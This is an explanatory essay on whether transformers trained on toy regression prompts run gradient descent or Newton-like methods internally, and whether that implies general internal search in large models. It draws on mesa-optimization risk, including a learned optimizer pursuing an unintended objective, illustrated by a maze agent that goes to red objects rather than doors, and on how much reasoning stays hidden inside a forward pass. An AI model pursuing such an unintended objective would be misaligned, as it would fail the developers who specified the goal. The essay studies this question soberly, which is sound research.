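# Do toy in-context regression results show that large AI models develop general internal search?

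## The argument from toy regression to general search

In-context learning is a language model's ability to improve at a task from examples in its prompt, while its weights (the numbers set by training) stay unchanged. Researchers have studied it by training small networks on regression problems, where the task is to fit a line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, to data points. Some of these networks compute something close to gradient descent, the standard optimization algorithm of machine learning, while they process a single prompt. Some readers reasoned that if a small network can learn to run an optimization algorithm that nobody programmed into it, then large language models may already search internally for ways to reach goals, or may do so as they grow. Developers would have reason to worry about such search, since it might serve a goal that nobody chose. But this conclusion about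 large models requires several assumptions beyond the regression results.

### Examples in a prompt

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "in-context learning" in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which presented GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. They typically placed 10 to 100 solved examples of a task before the question. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with more examples.

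It isn't obvious what the model learns from such a list. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a prompt that pairs "maison" with "house" and "chat" with "cat" and ends with "chien", which a language model completes with "dog". The model may have learned something from the two pairs, or it may have already known the French word and used the pairs only to identify the task as translation. Brown and colleagues deliberately left this open and used their term for both possibilities.

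GPT-3 and its successors are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. The characteristic part of a layer is attention: each position in the text computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from every position up to and including itself, and the better the match, the more it takes in of what that other position has to offer. For the vector e at position t, the update is roughly

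e_t ← e_t + Σ_s a_ts v_s

where v_s is the value vector that position s supplies and a_ts is the weight that the match between query and key produces. In ordinary transformers a function called softmax makes these weights positive and makes them add up to one. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately, and the next layer begins. After the last layer the network reads its prediction of the next token off the final vector.

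A forward pass is one run from the bottom of the stack to the top. The arrow in the formula means that a layer adds a correction to an existing vector, so a forward pass is a series of updates to the same set of vectors.

### Fitting a line by small steps

Linear regression starts from pairs (x_1, y_1), ..., (x_k, y_k) and looks for a weight vector w such that w·x_i comes close to y_i for every pair. The usual measure of failure is the squared error

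L(w) = ½ Σ_i (y_i − w·x_i)²

and least squares is the method that picks the w with the smallest L. Gradient descent gets there gradually. It starts from some guess, finds the direction in which L rises fastest (the gradient, ∇L), and takes a step the other way:

w ← w − η ∇L(w) = w + η Σ_i (y_i − w·x_i) x_i

The number η sets the step size. For example, the points (1, 2) and (2, 4) lie on the line y = 2x. If w starts at 0 and η = 0.1, the first step gives w = 1, the second 1.5, and the third 1.75. Each step halves the remaining distance to the right answer, 2.

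The same procedure trains neural networks on a vastly larger scale. In the lecture notes *Deep Learning for Physicists*, Hanada (2026) presents training a network to tell cats from dogs as conceptually no different from fitting a curve to points. The argument here involves two kinds of gradient descent, which are easy to confuse. Developers run the outer one, which adjusts the network's weights over many training steps and then stops. The inner one, if it exists, takes place inside a single forward pass, after training is over. It would adjust a temporary w, held in the network's activations (the vectors it computes during the pass), to reduce the in-context objective, which is the error on the examples in the prompt.

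Gradient descent is a loop, and a loop can be unrolled into a sequence of steps. According to the Alignment Forum post *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation*, the idea that a transformer might run gradient descent is appealing because its stack of layers already has the shape of an unrolled loop, so each layer could carry out one step.

Regression is also convenient for experiments. Garg and colleagues drew a random function for every prompt, listed some inputs with their outputs, and trained a transformer to give the output for a new input. With linear functions of 20 variables, the network nearly matched the accuracy of least squares, which is optimal for that problem. Accuracy alone does not show which method the network uses, but von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues argued in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) that it is gradient-based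 optimization. They had argued the same earlier for networks trained explicitly on regression prompts. In 2023 they extended the argument to small transformers trained only to predict the next element of a synthetic sequence, which is closer to how developers train language models.

### What counts as an optimizer

The word "mesa-optimization" in that title comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through a space of possible outputs, policies, plans or the like for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented inside the system.

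This definition is about mechanism, so only a network's internal workings can settle whether it is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well but optimizes nothing, because its designer did the searching. Similarly, a network can get excellent scores without being an optimizer, since training may have left it with a set of good rules of thumb. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about image classifiers in general.

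*Risks from Learned Optimization* calls a trained network that runs its own optimization process a mesa-optimizer (from the Greek for "below") and the training procedure that produced it the base optimizer. Each has its own objective. Programmers specify the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever the base optimizer found that worked well in training. The paper's concern is that a developer might produce a powerful optimization process without intending to, and that this process might pursue the wrong objective. In its example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may competently navigate to the red objects.

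They also had an argument for expecting search to appear, and it explains why people were primed to see regression results as an early sighting. Suppose that training has a budget P of optimization power, measured in bits (one bit halves the set of remaining options). Building a network that can do x bits of searching for itself costs f(x) of the budget. What is left goes into tuning the network's behaviour directly, and has to stretch over N kinds of situation that each demand different behaviour. Training would then favour the x that maximizes

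(P − f(x)) / N + x

An extra bit of search at run time is worthwhile if it requires fewer than N extra bits of training effort. This condition is hard to meet in a narrow environment but almost always met in a very diverse one. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, but it is plausible that diversity favours search, and text written by millions of people about everything is about as diverse as training data gets. They add that predicting human behaviour might require something like a human process of judgment.

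They also describe some obstacles to this. Search takes computation at the moment of use, so pressure towards quick answers favours rules worked out in advance. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so training may never produce an optimizer if most of the algorithm has to be in place before it helps at all. They call this the problem of reachability. They admit that their worry assumes that search brings coherent objectives with it, and that search may turn out to be neither necessary nor sufficient for the behaviour they fear.

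### Search inside a forward pass and search on the page

Language models plainly do search in one sense. A model produces one token per forward pass, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text. A model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers can try a route, reject it and go back. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) describes summaries of such reasoning from Google's Gemini on block-stacking puzzles. The summaries resemble a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before returning for the next, with the written tokens as working memory. This kind of search happens largely in the written text, and we can learn little about it from small regression networks.

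The argument concerns search within one forward pass, where there is no text to read. Such a search would have to be short. According to *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), information inside a pass can travel at most as many steps as the network has layers, whereas writing out T tokens gives the model T passes in sequence. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses a finer measure, the longest chain of elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications, that a model can carry out between one readable token and the next. For Google's open Gemma 3 models at full input length, the paper's upper bounds range from 4,490 operations in the smallest model examined to 11,662 in the largest. These bounds count individual arithmetic operations, so the number of meaningful reasoning steps must be far lower.

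*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) illustrates the gap with a task in which a model must pick the first move on the one branch of a graph that leads to a target. Without writing anything down, a March 2026 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 beat chance on problems that need up to seven steps of looking ahead. Models trained to write the search out solved problems of twenty steps, the longest tested. A limit on depth does not rule out internal search, since seven steps is still planning of a sort and a few steps of gradient descent can fit a line quite well.

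### The inference, premise by premise

Spelled out, the argument from toy regression to general search runs as follows.

1. The small networks run an optimization algorithm, and do not merely match the outputs of one on familiar data.
2. This does not depend on the simplified architectures and training set-ups that researchers used.
3. Pretrained language models learn in context the same way.
4. Optimization of this kind is general search, or grows into it.

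These premises would imply that frontier models, the most capable of their time, probably contain goal-directed internal search or will develop it. General search here means a process that takes in a wide range of goals and finds actions or plans that achieve them.

Premise 1 is about mechanism, as the 2019 definition requires. A good match on data like the training data is weak support for it, because two procedures can agree on all such inputs and still differ on unfamiliar ones. Premise 2 is needed because the clearest results come from networks without softmax, on problems chosen because they are easy to analyze mathematically.

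Premise 3 extends the argument beyond toy settings. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists gradient descent as one of several interpretations of in-context learning, including Bayesian inference, and von Oswald and colleagues claim to explain in-context learning only in the settings they considered. The premise is hard to apply to the prompt about French animals, because if the model already knows the word for dog, it is not clear what gradient descent would fit.

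Premise 4 is the largest step in the argument. A regression network, if it searches at all, searches among candidate values of w to minimize squared error on a handful of examples, whereas a planner searches among courses of action and scores them by their predicted consequences. One could accept the first three premises and still hold that language models do nothing more alarming inside a forward pass than fit small statistical models to their prompts. Readers even dispute whether a network with a single built-in objective should be called an optimizer.

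The strong version of the argument fails if any of its four premises is false, but its conclusion could still be true. Large models might contain general search for reasons unrelated to regression, such as the pressure from diverse tasks that Hubinger and colleagues describe, and researchers can look for it directly in those models.

A weaker version claims only that training can produce an internal optimizer. For this, premise 1 is enough, and it has to hold for just one network, provided that fitting a regression counts as optimization. This modest claim still matters, because if ordinary training can produce gradient descent inside a transformer, then learned optimizers are not in general too intricate for training to find. It is also less novel than the excitement suggested. Hubinger and colleagues could already cite experiments in which recurrent networks (networks that process a sequence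 one step at a time) had learned optimization algorithms. They expected that producing a mesa-optimizer with the methods of 2019 would require an artificial set-up designed for the purpose, and a transformer trained only on regression problems fits that description rather well.

Some readers of the first papers took them to support the weak version. A LessWrong post, *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, quotes the commenter davidad, who saw strong evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice. Others moved towards the strong version, and *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* opens with a theory then in circulation that GPT itself learns from its prompt by gradient descent.

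## How a transformer can fit a regression in one forward pass

The idea that a transformer might run gradient descent on its prompt dates from late 2022. Garg and colleagues had released their regression experiments that August, and two groups then tried to work out how such a network gets its answers. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) released *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* in November, and von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) released *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* in December. The second paper is dated 2023 because its conference version appeared that year.

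Both groups wrote down weights that would make a transformer carry out gradient descent. This proves only that such weights exist. Experiments show fairly clearly that training finds them in the smallest networks, but the results for deeper networks are more complicated.

### More than memory

Garg and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with 9.5 million parameters, similar in design to OpenAI's GPT-2, on linear functions of 20 variables. They divided the squared error by 20, so a network that always answered 0 would score about 1. The weight vector w has 20 unknown entries, so 20 examples are just enough for least squares to determine it and reach zero error. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40.

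Memorizing weight vectors cannot explain this result, so the network must compute its answer from the examples. Training used 32 million weight vectors. If the network had stored them all and used the best one for each new prompt, its error would still have been around 0.2. Garg and colleagues also trained a network on only 10,000 distinct weight vectors. The best stored vector would then have given an error of about 0.5, yet this network did about as well as the first.

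Garg and colleagues also compared their network with some simple methods, one of which estimates w by averaging the products y_i x_i over the k examples. One step of gradient descent from w = 0 gives w = η Σ_i y_i x_i, which is the same average if η = 1/k. The network was far more accurate than this estimate, so the 12-layer transformer does more than one plain gradient step on a regression prompt.

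### One attention layer as one gradient step

The construction by von Oswald and colleagues needs only one layer of linear self-attention, which is attention without the softmax. The weight that position j gives to position i is therefore the dot product of j's query vector and i's key vector. Each example token holds both an input and its output, (x_i, y_i), and the query token holds (x_q, 0), with a zero in place of the answer.

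Gradient descent updates w, but no token in the prompt contains w. The way around this is to rewrite the update to the weights as an update to the data. One step changes w by

Δw = η Σ_i (y_i − w·x_i) x_i

and the error on example j is then

y_j − (w + Δw)·x_j = (y_j − Δw·x_j) − w·x_j

The right-hand side keeps the old w and subtracts Δw·x_j from each target instead, which has the same effect on the errors as changing the weights. The network therefore doesn't have to store w. If w starts at 0, the y-slot of each token holds the target minus the current fit's prediction.

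With w = 0, the amount to subtract from target j is

Δw·x_j = η Σ_i y_i (x_i·x_j)

This already looks like attention, since it is a sum over positions of something that position i supplies, weighted by how well i matches j. The key matrix W_K and the query matrix W_Q both keep x and erase y, so the match between two positions is x_i·x_j. The value matrix W_V erases x and flips the sign of y, so position i supplies (0, −y_i). A last matrix P, which every attention layer has, multiplies the result by η. Adding the result to the token gives

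(x_j, y_j) ← (x_j, y_j − η Σ_i y_i (x_i·x_j))

The sum includes only the solved examples. The query token gets the same update, so its empty slot changes from 0 to −Δw·x_q. Flipping the sign gives the prediction of a linear model that has taken one gradient step.

In the earlier example, with the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.1, the first gradient step took w from 0 to 1, so the prediction for a query of 3 is 3. The attention layer produces the same prediction without computing w. It multiplies each target by the product of its input and the query, adds the results, and multiplies the sum by the step size: 0.1 × (2×(1×3) + 4×(2×3)) = 0.1 × (6 + 24) = 3.

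The same layer also lowers the two targets from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2. A second copy of the layer then works on what is left:

| Layers applied | Targets left to explain | w in ordinary gradient descent | Prediction for x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 and 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 1.75 | 5.25 |

The predictions close in on the right answer, 6.

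Akyürek and colleagues gave a more laborious construction. They showed that a single ordinary transformer layer, with softmax and a feed-forward network, can copy part of one vector into another, multiply two parts, divide, or take a weighted sum. They then chained these operations across several layers to perform a gradient step on one example. The same operations can perform ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, by processing one example at a time. Their construction is closer to real transformers, but it is less clear that training ever produces it.

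### What training finds in a single layer

Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether training produces the simpler construction. They trained one layer of linear self-attention on prompts of ten noiseless pairs with ten-dimensional inputs, drawing new tasks at every training step. They compared it with the constructed layer, after tuning that layer's only free parameter, the step size. The two layers had the same error. On 10,000 new tasks, their predictions were nearly identical and changed in almost the same way when the query changed slightly.

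Two different algorithms could still agree this well, as von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge, so they also compared the weights. After they corrected for an arbitrary scale factor, the trained matrices visibly matched the constructed ones. A layer with weights halfway between the trained and constructed values worked just as well as either. They also applied the trained layer repeatedly, though it had not been trained for this. After they scaled its update down to three quarters of its original size, the error kept falling for 50 rounds, as it did for gradient descent. On inputs larger than those in training, the trained layer and gradient descent got worse in the same way.

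This is unusually direct evidence of how the layer works, because the gradient step can be read off the weights. The match with gradient descent depends on varied training data. A layer trained repeatedly on the same 128 tasks did not develop it, but a few thousand tasks were enough to make it nearly perfect.

There is also a mathematical reason for the match. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, considered inputs and weight vectors drawn from a standard normal distribution, with some noise added to the outputs. They proved that among all possible weights for one layer of linear self-attention, those with the lowest expected error give the prediction

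ŷ = η Σ_i y_i (x_i·x_q)

for one particular step size η. This is exactly one step of gradient descent from w = 0.

The proof starts from the fact that ridge regression is the best possible predictor for this task. Ridge regression inverts a matrix built from the inputs, which one layer without softmax cannot do because it can only multiply and add. The best such layer is therefore the one whose implied w is closest to the ridge solution on average. Because the inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, that w is a multiple of Σ_i y_i x_i.

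The theorem supports the claim that such a layer runs a gradient step, but it also makes the finding look less like a sign of a general tendency to optimize, because a gradient step is the best algorithm the layer can implement. Mahankali and colleagues found that this hardly depends on the task. Even if the outputs come from a random neural network instead of a linear function, the best layer still takes one gradient step on a *linear* regression. They attribute this to the architecture, which prevents the layer from using any more complicated structure in the outputs.

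A theorem about the lowest error does not establish where training ends up. For regression prompts, Zhang and others proved in 2023 that training does reach the optimum, a result summarized by Mahankali and colleagues. In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied the corresponding question for next-token prediction. Their sequences follow the rule x_{t+1} = W x_t, with a new matrix W for each sequence. One linear layer predicts each element from those before it, and training starts from weights with a convenient diagonal structure. They proved that training converges to a layer that performs one gradient step on the matching least-squares problem if the distribution of the first element meets a certain condition. Independent, normally distributed coordinates with mean zero satisfy this condition.

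They also found that without the condition, the trained layer does not in general perform plain gradient descent. Even when it does, one step may not be enough to solve the task. If the first element comes from a standard normal distribution, the layer takes its gradient step but fails to recover the rule that generates the sequence. So ordinary training can produce a layer that takes a gradient step, but this depends on details of the data, and the layer doesn't always predict well.

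### Why deeper networks learn preconditioning

Training a transformer with several layers usually produces a faster method than the repeated plain gradient steps in the table above, because plain gradient descent is slow on most regression problems.

Suppose a problem has two directions with curvatures 1 and 100. If a and b are the remaining distances to the minimum along each, the loss is L = ½(a² + 100b²). A gradient step multiplies a by 1 − η and b by 1 − 100η. Any step size above 0.02 makes b grow, so the steep direction limits progress in the shallow one. With η = 0.01, b reaches zero in one step, but a shrinks by only 1% per step and takes about 458 steps to reach 1% of its starting value. Even the best fixed step size, just under 0.02, needs about 230. The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, here 100, is called the condition number, and the number of plain gradient steps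 needed grows in proportion to it. A network with a few dozen layers can't run hundreds of steps in one forward pass.

The remedy is preconditioning, which means rescaling the directions so that their curvatures become more equal. In the simplest version, a matrix A multiplies the gradient:

w ← w − A ∇L(w)

If A leaves the first direction alone and divides the second by 100, one step reaches the minimum in both.

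If the inputs spread in the same directions in every prompt, training can fix a suitable A in the key and query matrices. Mahankali and colleagues proved that the best single layer does this. Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-Step Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning?*, extended the result to looped transformers, which apply the same layer several times. If each prompt has enough examples and the key, query and value matrices are restricted to a suitable form, the best looped network takes one preconditioned gradient step per loop. Its A is close to the inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix, which describes how far the inputs spread in each direction. For inputs with no preferred direction, they also proved that training converges to this solution. To their knowledge, this was the first such proof for more than one layer.

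A fixed preconditioner A can correct only the stretching that all prompts share. But ten random points always spread further in some directions than others by chance, and these directions differ from prompt to prompt. To correct for that, the network has to compute a preconditioner from the prompt itself.

Trained networks do this too. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a network that applies one linear attention layer twice, it beat two steps of plain gradient descent. A variant that they named GD++ matched it almost perfectly. In GD++ each layer takes its gradient step on the targets and also changes the inputs:

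x_j ← x_j − γ Σ_i x_i (x_i·x_j)

This takes almost no extra computation, because the layer already computes the matches x_i·x_j, and position i only has to supply x_i along with −y_i. In a direction with curvature λ, it changes the curvature to λ(1 − γλ)², which reduces large curvatures much more than small ones. With γ = 0.005, for example, curvatures of 1 and 100 become about 0.99 and 25. If the next layer uses γ = 0.02, they become about 0.95 and 6.25, so two layers cut the condition number from 100 to below 7. The query goes through the same change as the examples, so the correct answer stays the same.

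With prompts of 25 examples, the trained weights had a γ of 0.099, close to the value that best equalizes the curvatures. Anything above 0.1 would have made the problem much worse. A network with five separate layers also matched GD++ closely once each layer had its own η and γ, but the halfway test with the weights failed for this network. Von Oswald and colleagues suspected that they needed a better correction for arbitrary scale factors. Without that test, the evidence for the five-layer network comes mostly from its predictions, which matched GD++ less closely on inputs far from the training range.

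### Newton's method and other candidates

Akyürek and colleagues trained ordinary transformers of 1 to 16 layers on regression problems, mostly with eight-dimensional inputs, and found that the textbook method closest to a network's predictions depended on the network's depth. One gradient step was the closest match for a single layer, though not a good one. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares. When the examples contained noise, the deep networks' predictions shifted to ridge regression with the statistically optimal penalty for that amount of noise.

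They also examined a trained network with probes, which are small models trained to read a given quantity from another network's activations. The sum Σ_i y_i x_i became readable around layer 7, and the least-squares weight vector around layer 12. This order makes sense if the network computes the weights in steps, but it does little to identify the algorithm, since gradient descent and ridge regression both use that sum. The probes also had to be nonlinear to work well, whereas the constructions store these quantities in a form that a linear probe could read.

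Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, went further and argued that deep networks don't run gradient descent at all. Their candidate was a version of Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. Least squares needs the inverse of the matrix S = Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ, and this method improves a guess M at the inverse using only multiplication and subtraction:

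M ← 2M − M S M

In the worked example, S is 1² + 2² = 5 and Σ_i y_i x_i is 10. If M starts at 0.1, Newton's method updates it to 0.15, 0.1875 and 0.1992, close to the true inverse of S, 0.2. The resulting predictions for x = 3 are 3, 4.5, 5.625 and about 5.98, while gradient descent gives 3, 4.5, 5.25 and 5.625. Newton's method is more accurate from the third prediction on because each iteration squares the relative error (½, ¼, 1/16, 1/256), whereas a gradient step in this example halves it.

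Fu and colleagues used the same network and task as Garg and colleagues, and took a prediction from every layer. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer improved the predictions by about as much as three Newton iterations. Some layers improved them by as much as hundreds of gradient descent steps. They then made the problem harder by using curvatures of 1 and 100 and a new random orientation for every prompt, so that no fixed preconditioner could help. Gradient descent now needed about 2,000 steps, far more than a 12-layer network could run at one step per layer. The transformer still performed like 21 Newton iterations, as it had on the easier problem.

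This rules out one plain gradient step per layer for these networks. Fu and colleagues claim only that the networks approximate *some* second-order method, and the result doesn't prove that the method is Newton's. They also proved that a transformer with k + 8 layers can run k Newton iterations. That construction adds one iteration per layer, whereas the trained layers achieved three, so the trained network can't be using that exact construction. Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024) showed in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* that even attention without softmax can carry out a Newton step for inverting a matrix in two layers.

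The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because both describe a network that improves its fit layer by layer and corrects for curvature. Von Oswald and colleagues noted that GD++ resembles the first terms of a series for a matrix inverse, and Fu and colleagues mention later work in which a variant of gradient descent imitates Newton's method. By 2026 the gradient-descent account had become standard enough to appear in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, which presents preconditioned gradient descent as something trained transformers can implement on regression prompts. Research has also extended beyond linear regression to classification. In *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026), a transformer layer trained to imitate ordinary gradient descent learned a normalized version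 of it instead.

Such a network can depart far from textbook methods. In *A Transformer-Derived Iterative Preconditioner* (November 2026), Lutz, Haris and colleagues trained a transformer with ordinary softmax attention to solve systems of 15 linear equations, rewarding only accurate predictions. To make the result easier to analyze, they built random rotations of the data into every layer. These rotations leave the problem unchanged but stop the network from relying on particular coordinates. The network's errors fell with depth in a pattern that matched neither gradient descent nor conjugate gradient, the standard fast solver.

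The weights were so simple that two numbers per layer were enough to reproduce the network's predictions closely. Each layer adds a weighted mixture of the equations to every equation, changing both sides in the same way so that the solution stays the same. This reduced the median condition number from roughly 3,000 to below 10 at the best layer. Lutz and colleagues turned the procedure into an algorithm that needs no neural network, and it improved the condition number of all 31 matrices they took from a public collection of real-world problems.

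So training can find a useful numerical method that the network's developers did not know about, which is more than the weak version of the argument requires. But that method is a better way to solve linear equations, which is what the network was trained to do.

### From regression prompts to next-token prediction

All the trained networks described so far, apart from the one in Zheng and colleagues' proof, learned from prompts laid out as regression problems. The next-token predictors that von Oswald and colleagues described in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* had no such layout to rely on. They had to continue sequences of vectors. In the basic version a linear rule generates each vector from the one before it, with a new rule for every sequence. A good predictor has to infer the rule from the sequence so far, which is again a regression problem. The in-context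 objective is

L_t(Φ) = ½ Σ_s ‖x_{s+1} − Φ x_s‖²

where the sum covers the steps already seen and the matrix Φ is the network's current estimate of the rule.

Before a network can minimize this objective, it has to assemble the training pairs. A probe could recover the previous element almost perfectly from the first layer's output, and the attention weights confirmed that each position attended to itself and the one just before it. The first layer thus joins neighbouring elements into pairs that later layers can use as examples.

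When a single layer of linear attention received inputs already paired with their outputs, its trained weights again implemented one gradient step almost exactly. Deeper networks were harder to interpret. A formula with 16 parameters per attention head, instead of the original 3,200, reproduced the behaviour of a six-layer linear network, so the trained network has a lot of structure. But the formula was too convoluted to read as an algorithm.

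Von Oswald and colleagues therefore looked for signs of step-by-step optimization. In their proposed algorithm for deep networks, the layers build up a preconditioned version of the current input instead of each taking a plain gradient step. With enough layers, a single gradient step then gives the least-squares answer. If a network works like this, both the next element and the preconditioned input should become easier to decode at each successive layer. They found both trends using linear probes, in the linear networks and in complete transformers with softmax and feed-forward layers.

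The error curves also fit the proposed algorithm. A network's predictions improve as a sequence gets longer, because it has more pairs to learn from. For ordinary transformers with 3 and 7 attention layers, the error fell in almost exactly the same way as for 3 and 7 steps of the algorithm. Von Oswald and colleagues had tuned the algorithm to perform as well as possible, not to imitate the networks, so the tuning didn't build in this match. But the match concerns only the error, and a probe can detect a quantity that later layers don't use. The case for the deep networks is good, but less direct than reading a gradient step off the weights of a single layer.

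Von Oswald and colleagues also designed a new type of attention layer that solves the least-squares problem outright. Two-layer networks that combined an ordinary layer with the new one performed better than all the others, and ordinary transformers came closer to that performance as they got deeper. The researchers count this as evidence for their theory. It seems weaker than their other evidence, since a built-in least-squares solver should help on a least-squares task however the ordinary networks work.

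The method can also fit curves. A feed-forward network can first turn the inputs into suitable features, and attention can then fit a linear model to those features. The 2022 experiments showed this on sine waves, and the networks in the later paper did something similar when the rule behind a sequence was nonlinear.

Von Oswald and colleagues gave the sequence predictors ordinary regression prompts, in which inputs and outputs alternate, a task the networks had never trained on. The networks got better with more examples, but they did worse than a proper regression would, and at first their error briefly rose. This happened because a layer that joins every element to its predecessor correctly pairs each input with its output, but also pairs each output with the next, unrelated input. When von Oswald and colleagues ran ordinary least squares on the same overlapping pairs, its error briefly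 rose in the same way.

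## Whether the trained networks learned a general algorithm

The sequence predictors showed the same brief rise in error as ordinary least squares, which is useful evidence about their method. Every accurate method gives nearly the right answer on familiar data, so shared mistakes are better evidence of a network's method than shared successes.

### Running an algorithm and matching its outputs

A network runs an algorithm if the steps of its forward pass correspond to the algorithm's steps. It should then give the algorithm's answer on every input, including inputs unlike any in training and inputs on which the algorithm fails. A network merely matches an algorithm on the training distribution if their answers agree there, however the network produces them. For example, a printed multiplication table matches long multiplication up to 12 × 12, but it doesn't contain the answer to 713 × 88.

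An out-of-distribution test uses inputs drawn differently from the training inputs. It has to compare the network's output with the algorithm's output rather than the correct answer, because gradient descent with a fixed step size can fail on unfamiliar data. With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.1, each step halved the distance to the right answer, w = 2. Doubling the inputs gives the pairs (2, 4) and (4, 8) on the same line, but with the same step size, w starts at 0 and alternates between 4 and 0 forever. A network that ran this algorithm would have to fail in the same way.

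Larger targets, by contrast, don't change how quickly gradient descent converges. If the inputs stay at 1 and 2 but the targets grow tenfold to 20 and 40, w goes through 10, 15 and 17.5 on its way to 20. Every error is ten times as large as before and every squared error 100 times as large, but the error in w still halves at each step. Least squares and Newton's method also do equally well in relative terms, since their predictions are proportional to the targets too. If a network does much worse than this on larger targets, its step size isn't the reason.

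Another test is to add layers. If each layer carries out a step of an iterative method, precision should keep improving until rounding errors limit it. Reading the weights gives the most direct evidence, but researchers have done this only for small or specially simplified networks.

### Precision and larger targets

Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, applied the tests of depth and of larger targets to ordinary transformers. Their problems had 20 examples, five unknowns and no noise, so an exact answer existed. Over the first few layers, the networks' error fell faster than gradient descent's did over the same number of steps, as Fu and colleagues had also found. The improvement then levelled off, with very little difference between networks of 32 and 64 layers. The best squared error was around 10⁻⁸, whereas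 the 32-bit arithmetic in these experiments allows about 10⁻¹⁴, which gradient descent reaches if it runs for long enough.

This plateau is weak evidence against premise 1. A squared error of 10⁻⁸ means a typical error of 0.0001, which is accurate enough for most statistical purposes. The error would also level off if a network carried out the right steps with imprecise arithmetic.

The result for larger targets is stronger evidence against a general algorithm. Liu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on problems with a fixed range of curvatures, so that one step size for gradient descent suits them all. They then tested it with hidden weights ten times as large, which made the targets ten times as large too. The transformer's squared error rose by a factor of 10⁸, whereas it would have risen by a factor of 100 if the predictions had scaled with the targets. Gradient descent with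 a fixed number of steps kept the same order of precision.

Liu and colleagues traced the problem to multiplication. Gradient descent and Newton's method both consist of moving numbers between positions, adding them in fixed proportions and multiplying them together. When they trained transformers on each operation separately, models with two layers learned to move and add numbers with a squared error of 10⁻⁸, but even models with eight layers only reached 10⁻⁶ on multiplication.

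Softmax attention would explain both the plateau and the collapse on larger targets. With softmax weights, each position takes in an average of value vectors, which can't be larger than the largest of them. The value vectors are linear functions of the layer's input, so if the input grows tenfold, the output can grow only about tenfold, whereas the square of the input would grow a hundredfold. Liu and colleagues proved that one single-head softmax attention layer cannot square its inputs exactly for all possible inputs. A gradient step needs the products y_i (x_i·x_q), so a softmax network has to approximate them, and it is trained to do so only within the training range.

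Linear self-attention doesn't have this problem because its attention weights are products. Neither does BaseConv, a type of network that multiplies numbers directly and combines them along the sequence with long filters. Liu and colleagues call such designs polynomial architectures. When they set the weights of a BaseConv network by hand to run gradient descent, it reached an error of 10⁻¹³, and rounding errors did not build up much even over 100 layers. But when they trained BaseConv on regression problems in the usual way, it did no better than a transformer, so training did not produce the exact algorithm even though the architecture could implement it.

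Liu and colleagues then taught the networks the algorithm one step at a time. Each network received the examples and a current guess at w, and had to output the gradient. The main obstacle to precision was random variation between batches of training problems, so they adjusted the learning rate according to how consistent the batches were, and averaged successive updates to the weights. Trained this way, three-layer networks of both kinds learned the gradient with an error of 10⁻¹³. When applied repeatedly, as in ordinary gradient descent, these networks solved regression problems about 100,000 times more precisely than the best transformers. Liu and colleagues also trained a network to take up to four steps at once, with an error of 10⁻¹⁰.

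On larger targets, BaseConv's performance dropped 10,000 times less than the transformer's. But the linear attention network did almost as badly as the transformer, and its estimates eventually diverged. So a network can have the right operations available, learn from exact gradients, and still learn a method that works only near its training data. The experiment also can't show that ordinary training leads to gradient descent, because the researchers supplied both the loop and the correct answer for each step.

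### Unfamiliar sizes and directions

Ordinary transformers also fail on much simpler problems. *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* (Naim, Fouilhé and Asher, 2024) reports results from more than 30 small transformers trained on functions of a single input, f(x) = ax + b. A 12-layer network trained with a and b drawn from a standard normal distribution was almost perfect on new functions of the same kind. When the spread of a and b was ten times as large, its mean squared error was 73.5, compared with 199 for always answering 0. Least squares would still have been exact, because the data contained no noise.

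The networks' predictions also never went beyond certain limits, which Naim and colleagues call boundary values. These were often close to the largest and smallest values in training. Training on a wider range of functions moved the limits outwards but made the networks less precise. Naim and colleagues conclude that the networks do not use linear regression. The boundary values alone don't establish this, since a network could run a regression correctly and then cap its answer at these limits.

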